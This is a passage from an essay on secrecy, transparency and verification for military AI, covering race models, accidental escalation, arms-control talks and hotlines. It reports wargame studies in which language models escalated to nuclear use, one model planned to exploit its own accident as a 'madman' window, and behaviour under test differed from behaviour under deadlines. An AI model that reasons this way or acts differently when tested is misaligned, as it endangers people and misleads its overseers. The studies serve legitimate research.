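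Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this structure for two states but added luck. In their model, the state with the higher score only has a better chance of winning:

P(state 1 wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores. *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by half a point wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1, and more than 99% if *m* is 10.

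In one model of a race between states, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the plotted example, private knowledge becomes safer when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are nearly level drop their precautions to win. The reduction in competition is greater when a small lead gives little advantage.

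In an extension of the model, the loser also runs dangerous trials. This is closer to military AI, since armed forces on both sides field AI and the loser's weapons can malfunction too. Overall risk goes up in this version because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care.

The paper illustrates the results with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. In this case poor information fed an arms race, but accurate information didn't end it, since the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965.

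Openness can also speed up a race, as it did when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The launch proved that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and Washington sped up a programme that it had not treated as urgent. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also found that the gap between rivals matters. In its model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

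This literature doesn't support an argument against openness about safety, although people sometimes cite it as one. In the first two models, the unknown is capability, and states can't observe their rivals' precautions, so each must infer them from the other's incentives. The testing game is about precautions, and in that game reliable information about them either helps or makes no difference.

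The models also describe a race for a single prize, in which a disaster hurts everyone equally. A missile that misses its target in fog is a problem only for its owner. A patrol drone that shoots at a foreign aircraft in peacetime fits the models better, because both sides could suffer.

### A safety warning can reveal progress

A document about safety often reveals something about capability. If a navy warns that its drone swarm confuses fishing boats with patrol boats, rivals learn both that the swarm has this fault and that it is advanced enough to test at sea.

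Ding (2026) modelled this problem for AI companies in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In the model, a laboratory finds proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets others protect themselves, but it also hints to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced projects find dangers more often. The competitor then decides whether to speed up its own research.

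Suppose, using invented numbers, that speeding up brings the competitor a benefit of 10 if the laboratory is ahead and 2 if it isn't, and a harm of 6 once the danger is confirmed. If the competitor thinks the laboratory has a 50% chance of being ahead, the expected benefit is half of 10 plus half of 2, or 6, which equals the harm. Above 50%, the competitor has a reason to hurry even if it fully believes the warning.

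Laboratories with the biggest leads have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. Voluntary warnings still lower the overall risk, even after counting the competitor's reaction, if a laboratory's only reason to speak is to reduce the risk of a shared accident. Outside rewards can change this by prompting warnings that add more risk through racing than they remove. Ding also found that adding a confidential channel makes each public warning less likely to trigger a race.

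Nobody has tested these predictions on states, but they suggest that armed forces should separate information about safety from information about capability where they can. For example, "We repeat all safety tests after every software update" reveals little about how good a weapon is, unlike "our drone finds 97% of submarines."

### An accident that looks like an attack

In February 1898, the US battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour, killing more than 250 sailors. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, and by the end of April the United States was at war with Spain, which ruled Cuba. A 1976 study for the US Navy concluded that a fire in a coal bunker had probably set off the ship's ammunition. The war had other causes and the cause of the explosion is still disputed, but the case shows how an accident can look like an attack when two governments already distrust each other.

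AI adds new ways for this to happen. A drone boat could lose its link, misclassify a foreign patrol vessel and open fire. The other government would see the shots but not the error, and would have to judge how likely a malfunction was. Suppose it puts the chance of a deliberate attack that month at 2%. If it thinks that such boats misfire in only 0.1% of months, then after the shots:

P(deliberate) ≈ 2 / (2 + 0.1) ≈ 95%

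If it thinks that they misfire in 2% of months, the result is 2 / (2 + 2), or 50%.

If a state's military AI has a reputation for near-perfect reliability, other states can mistake a real accident for an act of war. China's 2025 rules on online military information, which favour good news, could help build such a reputation. A public record of malfunctions would make a state's claim that an incident was an accident easier to believe, whether or not it was true, so the other side would still want logs or other evidence.

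Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built accidents of this kind into a simulation. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 crises, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that made the move learned that the escalation was accidental.

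Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose a step short of all-out nuclear war, and an accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war. The models also tried to exploit their own accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, and that this gave it a "madman" window. A government that did the same would have a reason not to explain its accident, even if explaining would calm the crisis.

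At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who tried only crises without deadlines would have thought it fairly restrained.

The simulation is weak evidence about real wars. Payne set the accident rate, 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced the three in the study. Evidence of how the models interpreted accidents comes mostly from their own written reasoning. The simulation does show that a hidden accident can turn a limited move into the worst outcome without either side choosing it, but it can't show how often real officers would mistake an accident for an attack.

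### Signals that software misreads

The best historical test case is a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether this was an attack. He reported a malfunction because he thought the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, not the heat of missile engines.

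The false alarm was more dangerous because it came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were terrible. It is unclear how close the world came to war, because Petrov's superiors would also have had to believe the alarm. But the system reported an attack that wasn't happening, and Petrov stopped the error because he had independent information and knew the system might be wrong. Secrecy about a rival's safety did not cause this false alarm, but suspicion makes any false alarm easier to believe.

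Modern software could misread words as well as sensor data. According to Yuan, the PLA is working on AI that combines open-source text for its commanders. Suppose the US Navy announces an exercise early to reassure Beijing. A program trained on past crises might have learned that such announcements often come before a deployment, and raise its estimate of the chance of an attack. The Americans would not know that their reassurance had backfired, because they wouldn't know what data the program was trained on.

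Yuan reports that Chinese analysts also worry about this opacity. They argue that it makes a crisis less stable because neither side can properly judge the basis of the other's AI-supported decisions or predict what will follow. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, expects the risk of escalation to rise if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, because outsiders don't understand how the PLA makes decisions or which data the software would use. Nouwens adds that PLA researchers see such command systems as a distant prospect. Both arguments are sensible, but they rest on reasoning, and no public case shows a state's text-reading software misjudging a rival in a real crisis.

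*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether it would help if each side knew which model the other used. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 questions, then put each question to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose restraint, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

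The share of nuclear choices ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, so an observer who knew only that the PLA used a Chinese model could infer little about the advice its officers received. Even knowing the exact model would not be enough, because all five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made nuclear choices more common.

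The questions were multiple-choice, with no opponent and no correct answer, and the researchers used a setting that makes answers fairly random. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the results don't show that any model is fit for nuclear decisions. They also describe an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of human experts.

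In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, language models ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models escalated at first. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, violent and nuclear actions were rare, and a later study found similar results for 12 newer models.

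In the strongest reply, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action on a scale from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.37 | |
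| Randomness almost switched off | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter therefore argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They ran each version only ten times, with one model and one peaceful starting point, and some escalation remained in every version. Still, their results are evidence that aggression is not a fixed property of language models.

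The calmer versions differed from the aggressive one by fewer than 50 words of instructions and one numerical setting. A foreign government could download the same model, test it for months and still not know how it would behave in a rival's command post, because it can't see the rival's instructions.

### Failures that others repeat

The Soviet Union kept the 1983 false alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Until then, engineers building missile-warning systems in other countries could not learn from the mistake. They may have found the problem themselves, and no known accident resulted from their ignorance.

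The argument that secrecy spreads accidents is hard to prove. There is plenty of evidence that states hide failures, but much less that publishing a particular failure would have prevented another, because nobody records accidents that don't happen. Knowing about a failure is also not always enough to prevent the next one. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets eleven days apart. The same armed force operated both batteries and knew about the first incident, but it did not correct the problem in time.

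The argument for sharing safety findings is stronger for AI than for most weapons, because rival forces increasingly use the same components. Chinese military researchers have trained systems on the outputs of American models, and Russian drones carry American processors. Suppose that three armed forces adapt the same free model, and that it mistakes a common type of medical truck for a missile launcher. Each force may discover the fault only after its own accident, but if the first to discover it publishes the finding, the other two may avoid theirs.

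A state that knows of a fault in its rival's military AI might prefer not to disclose it, since a fault that only makes the rival's missiles miss gives the state an advantage. But the state benefits if the rival fixes a fault that makes its drones fire on hospitals or neutral ships, or on the state's own patrols in peacetime. Governments that want to share information about some failures could start with faults of this second kind.

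### When secrecy keeps the peace

Uncertainty about whether a weapon works can discourage an attack. Suppose an attacker will invade only if it thinks the defender's drone swarm has less than a 40% chance of working. Without test results, it guesses 60% and does not invade. An honest test report would remove the deterrent if the true chance is 20% and strengthen it if the true chance is 90%.

States with weak systems gain most from silence, but it protects them only as long as states with good systems keep quiet too. If every state with a good system published its results, rivals would take silence as a sign of weakness. This may be one reason why armed forces keep results secret by habit instead of deciding case by case.

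Bluffing is riskier than silence, as the American reaction to Khrushchev's boasts showed. But complete secrecy prevents deterrence, because a weapon can't deter an opponent that doesn't know it exists. An opponent that knew about the weapon might back down before a war began. Stokes warned Congress that China's lack of transparency could one day lead to strategic surprise if it made breakthroughs in secret.

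Test results can also help an enemy make a system fail far more often than it did in testing. If a program misses 5% of vehicles, mostly those under a certain kind of net in low sunlight, an enemy who reads the report will use that net and move at dusk. The program could then miss nearly all of the enemy's vehicles. This is a strong reason to keep detailed results secret, but a weaker one to hide whether tests took place, who had to approve the weapon, or how many accidents the unit reported.

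Nuclear forces provide perhaps the best argument for secrecy. A state that is confident its missiles can survive a first strike can wait when an alarm sounds, as the Soviet Union could in 1983, and hiding missiles helps them survive. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts fear American AI could find China's land-based launchers and submarines. If the Pentagon published proof that its software detected 90% of hidden launchers, Beijing would have more reason to fire early in a crisis. Publishing the false alarm rate too might reassure Beijing somewhat, since about eleven in twelve alerts were wrong in the earlier example of a launcher search. But the Pentagon would hardly want to publish that rate either, because it would encourage China to build decoys.

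Most of these arguments justify secrecy about capability and weak points. They don't rule out openness about procedure, such as a rule that every update gets new tests. But a state can easily announce such a rule and still find it hard to prove that it follows it. A rival that was only half convinced would still rush in the testing game. The evidence most likely to convince it, such as logs or test data, is also the most useful to an enemy.

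*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses the work of Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists who think a main reason arms control is so rare is that inspections open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets a state needs for its security. The state may then prefer an arms race. The problem gets worse when the permitted and forbidden versions of a technology look alike. Two drones with different software can look identical, so inspectors might have to examine the software itself, which is what its owner most wants to hide.

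## What states have agreed to disclose and what could be checked

Arms inspectors have mostly counted objects. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. The inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts opened it and covered its warheads. The inspectors then counted the covered warheads but learned little about their design. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

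This method works for missiles because they are large, slow to move and change little from day to day. But an engineer can copy a targeting program onto a thousand drones, hide another version on a memory stick, and swap the two in minutes. Covering sensitive parts doesn't help, because a rival wants to check how the program picks targets, and seeing that would also show the rival how to fool it.

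Suppose a state promises to run only approved software on 1,000 drones, but 50 of them run something else. Inspectors who examine 10 drones at random have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 50 (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Four visits would raise the chance to about 87%. But if the state can put the approved software back on the 50 drones before the inspectors arrive, the chance drops to almost zero.

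### What a rival could still check

Some facts about a weapon are easier to check than its code.

| What the rival checks | What it learns | What leaks | How a state could cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test procedures | Which trials a weapon must pass | Little from the rules, more from watching a trial | Follow the rules only when visitors are present |
| Review procedures | Who must approve a weapon, and on what evidence | Almost nothing | Keep a secret route for urgent weapons |
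| Logs after an incident | What the weapon detected and what its operators ordered | Sensor quality and tactics | Withhold the log, or record false data |
| Hardware limits | What the weapon can't do, whatever its software | Design details | Change the parts after the inspection |
| Notice of exercises | Where and when uncrewed forces will operate | Some plans | Announce only part of the exercise |

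A watched test could be designed to reveal less about the hosts' system. For example, the visitors might bring 300 pictures of ambulances and hospital ships that the hosts have never seen. The hosts run their program on the pictures in a closed room and report only how many it marked as targets. If it marked none, the visitors can be 95% confident that the error rate on such pictures is below 1%. The two sides would have to limit the test to protected objects, since otherwise the visitors could bring pictures of their own camouflaged tanks and find out whether the camouflage works.

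The hosts could still cheat by testing a different program from the one on their drones. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cheating went undetected for years, even though regulators could buy the cars and had the legal power to demand answers. A foreign inspector could not buy the drones or compel the hosts to answer.

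Review procedures are the least risky thing for a state to disclose, and the Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons. A state could also publish yearly totals, such as 11 weapons reviewed, 2 rejected and 3 granted waivers. These totals would be of no use to an enemy, but a rival state couldn't verify them. Publishing false totals would be riskier for a government whose auditors and legislators can see the files.

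Logs could help a state show that a shooting was an accident. The difficulty is proving that nobody rewrote the log afterwards, and cryptography offers a partial solution:

1. Every minute, the computer on an uncrewed patrol boat turns its log into a fingerprint, a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the log produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the log from the string.
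2. The navy sends the fingerprints, but not the log, to a neutral country.
3. The boat fires on a foreign vessel. The navy says that the software misidentified it, and hands over the log for that hour.
4. The foreign government computes the fingerprints of the log it received and compares them with the stored ones. If they match, nobody has altered the log since the minute it was made.

This protects against a cover-up invented after the event, but not against a planned attack in which the boat writes a false log from the start. A navy with something to hide can also claim that the log sank with the boat.

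Hardware sets limits that no software update can remove. A boat without a gun can't shoot anyone by mistake, and a drone with fuel for 20 minutes can't fly for a day. But the same small computer can follow a target a pilot has marked or search for targets by itself, so counting chips doesn't show which of the two a weapon does. Ukrainian analysts had this problem with Russia's V2U drone even after taking several apart.

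Of the disclosures states have agreed to make, advance notice of military exercises has the longest record. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement among European and North American states, governments announce exercises of 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead and invite observers to those of 13,000 or more. Russia declared 12,700 troops for its Zapad exercise in 2017, but Western officials estimated several times as many. If a state gave similar notice of an exercise with 60 uncrewed boats, its neighbours could count the boats on radar but could not tell whether people or software were steering them.

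### Political promises since 2023

Governments have agreed to principles far more readily than to any of these checks.

| Text | States behind it | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 | Led it | Did not join |
| Summit call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Joined | Joined |
| Summit blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Joined | Did not join |
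| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | 2 | Joined | Joined |
| Summit declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 | Did not join | Did not join |

None of these texts is binding, and none requires a state to disclose test results, review decisions or accidents. The Political Declaration, which the United States launched in February 2023, comes closest to describing a full safety process. Its supporters, who include Britain and France but not Russia, agree that military AI should have legal reviews, testing throughout its service life and a way to switch it off. They also agree that its documentation should be open to audit, but only by their own defence staff. They agree to make public only their commitment to responsible use.

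The three summits are part of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series. The latest took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that weapons should always remain under human control and that the UN should help set rules. He also promised that China would "maintain policy transparency". A government can keep that promise by publishing its policies without disclosing what its forces do.

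Li's speech did not explain why China refused to sign, but a Beijing Daily reporter, Jin Liang, gave several reasons in an article that Geopolitechs summarizes. According to Jin, China found phrases like "responsible use" vague, worried that the rules would lock in the lead of countries that started early, and wanted room to catch up. Jin thought the United States wanted to protect its lead and avoid transparency, though this is a rival's reading of American motives. Jin also said that military secrecy makes compliance very hard to verify, so each country fears that the other would cheat. That fear is plausible, but it can't fully explain a refusal to sign a non-binding text.

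In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision. Both countries can still use AI to detect missiles, sort intelligence or recommend options to a president, and neither has to show the other how its command system works. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, call a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The statement is still useful as a public standard, because a leader who delegated the decision to software would be breaking a presidential promise.

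UN General Assembly votes show broad support for rules, but they don't create them. In December 2024, a resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. A year later, the Assembly asked the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish their draft text "with a view to future negotiations". The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but voted against this one. An earlier resolution asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons. The replies, which the Secretary-General compiled, are mostly statements of position, like the papers China submits to the CCW.

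### The expert group's report of September 2026

The CCW's 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In September 2026, its expert group finished three years of work on elements for a possible agreement and adopted them by consensus in a report. The report has no legal force, but the United States, China and Russia all accepted it. It builds on 11 guiding principles that CCW members, including those three, adopted by consensus in 2019. Those principles already covered legal reviews of new weapons.

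It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system by what the system can do. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the definition covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results, without the operator intervening. The chair explained in a United Nations transcript that a system's purpose or main function doesn't matter. A drone that could search for its own targets would therefore seem to be covered even if its owner planned to use it only against targets a pilot had chosen. The Pentagon's directive gives more weight to intended use.

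A definition based on capability is harder to evade in principle, but it is also harder to check because an update can add or remove the capability in minutes. EJIL: Talk! also points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that make up the "system" can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition could require a legal review of radars and software that are not themselves weapons.

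The group argued over a paragraph on legal review that covered both new weapons and changes to existing ones. According to the United Nations' transcript of the debate, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine said that some states not party to Additional Protocol I have good review procedures, while some parties have none. Britain wanted a fresh review only for changes with a "material" effect on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. It thought the paragraph's main value was a sentence encouraging states to share their review practices voluntarily, because this could build confidence in each other's standards.

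The adopted text still refers to legal reviews, but Turkey stated for the record that each state would carry them out according to its existing obligations. Turkey is not a party to the protocol, so this commits it to very little. It added that the text does not require anyone to share source code or training data. The review of modified weapons, which matters most for software, remains unsettled. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that France listed it among the missing elements at a planning meeting a week later. The American delegate agreed that the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications.

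The provisions on testing fared worse. The draft had called for evaluation that included simulations, and Ukraine and Australia wanted the word "realistic" added or kept. The draft also required weapons to be predictable and reliable, and their behaviour to be explainable and traceable. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version contains none of those four terms. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. France also named the technical characteristics of tests as a gap. The final version keeps a set of measures to reduce risk, which the chair said rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.

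The loss of "traceable" matters for any future exchange of logs. Britain explained during the debate that the term refers to reconstructing the data and steps behind an AI system's output, which investigators need to do after a wrong attack. Britain was willing to drop the word and keep only "explainable", but neither word was kept.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. Most wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. Published counts of supporters differ because they measure different things.

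| Count | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 76 | States ready in September to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 70 of them CCW members, according to Human Rights Watch |
| 98 | States that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one during the conference |
| 130 | Countries worldwide that favour a binding agreement of some kind |

The last two figures come from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. JURIST, a legal news site, reports the first of these, and *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the second. Even the smallest count includes a majority of CCW members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

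*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", and later that night "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and the word "negotiate", and an hour and a half later the draft contained neither.

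On 21 November the members gave the expert group a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and the group is to make a recommendation. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. Løvold, who favours a treaty, sees a process that lets Russia or the United States veto any binding rule. Both descriptions are fair, because the group now has to draft an instrument, which is more than it had to do before, but no state has promised to be bound by it.

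Russia's position has been consistent. Its delegate said in September that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He said each state should decide how to exercise human control, and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Løvold adds that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, which could have been a constraint or an excuse.

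The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September its delegate argued that states first needed to work out in more detail how existing law applies, possibly in smaller groups of lawyers and engineers. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons, as a "confidence building and transparency measure". This is the most direct offer of openness from a major military power in these talks. Each government would choose what to disclose, so the United States could describe its review procedure without revealing how often officials waive it.

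China said less. In September it welcomed the expert group's report, supported further development of rules within the CCW, and asked for a next mandate that everyone could accept. It neither asked for binding negotiations, as Austria, Brazil and Mexico did, nor argued against new rules, as Russia did. China risks little by taking this position, because Russian and American objections made a binding mandate unlikely anyway, and because China defines an unacceptable weapon so narrowly that a ban based on its definition would cover almost nothing an army wants.

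Singapore's delegate said that a binding agreement would hardly be effective without the states that can build these weapons, which is a serious argument for waiting. Supporters of a treaty can point to the ban on landmines. After CCW members failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada and others negotiated one outside the CCW within 18 months. More than 160 states joined, and each had to report its stockpiles every year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left when war in Europe made mines look useful again. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could legally require its members to report on testing every year, but it probably wouldn't bind the PLA or the Pentagon.

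### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Xiao and colleagues. Unofficial talks have been steadier, with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution holding 14 rounds since October 2019. These talks involve scholars and former officials, who can explore ideas without committing their governments.

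Two participants published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, summarizes them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries couldn't use the term for very different levels of autonomy.

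As of 17 September, a week before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi in Washington, neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals. Official talks on AI were still at the planning stage.

In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian suggests using a hotline only to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, contained, faked or spreading. The two sides would agree beforehand on a short form listing the time of the incident, the systems affected, how confident each side is about the cause, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain it. They would discuss blame later. Qi also thinks the two countries could eventually share some testing practices. These ideas are more concrete than anything in China's official papers, but Qi speaks as a scholar.

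The two militaries already have a hotline, and its record is poor. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the Chinese balloon that drifted across the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. An exchange of automated cyberattacks could be over by then. A prepared form might help somewhat, because a duty officer could fill it in without interpreting policy, but only if the leadership had authorized this in advance.

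Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that he would like the US and China to consider a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Such a moratorium would be as hard to verify as any other limit on software, unless the thresholds concerned something visible.

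### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, avoided that problem by regulating only what each side could see. In the 1960s, their warships had shadowed each other at close range, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967, Soviet ships scraped the destroyer USS Walker twice in two days. The agreement set no limit on the number or quality of ships. Captains had to keep clear of each other, avoid simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and signal their intentions. The navies gave several days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas, exchanged information about collisions, and met every year to go through complaints.

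Serious incidents became less frequent after the agreement, and the yearly meetings mostly continued through the 1980s, when other contacts broke down. Relations had also improved in the early 1970s, so the decline in incidents wasn't due to the agreement alone. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. But the agreement needed no inspectors, because each side could record the other's violations on camera.

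A version for military AI could likewise regulate behaviour instead of software. Uncrewed boats might have to stay 500 metres from foreign warships, keep their weapons pointed away, and show a particular light when no person is steering. A foreign crew could check the first two rules with radar and binoculars, whatever program the boat was running, but not the third. A navy whose boats kept breaking the rules would have to fix the boats or explain itself, but it wouldn't have to disclose any code.

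Such rules would fill a gap, because existing rules for encounters between warships give little guidance on how to treat an uncrewed vehicle. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines, near the ship that had launched it. China returned the drone five days later, after an argument about whether the seizure was lawful.

However, the comparison fails, partly because the 1972 agreement relied on captains who didn't want their own sailors to drown, and a navy that loses a cheap drone boat has less reason to be careful. The American and Soviet navies also met all over the world, so both gained from safer encounters. American and Chinese forces meet mainly near China, where Beijing objects to the American presence itself and may not want to make it safer. The two countries have held regular talks on maritime safety since 1998 and agreed on rules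 for encounters in 2014, but China suspended the talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024.

The biggest difference is that other states cannot observe most of the steps that make military AI safe or unsafe. A foreign crew can see a boat come too close, but cannot see whether its developers tested it in fog. Decision support software is even harder for rivals to check, because they cannot watch an officer approve a bad target.
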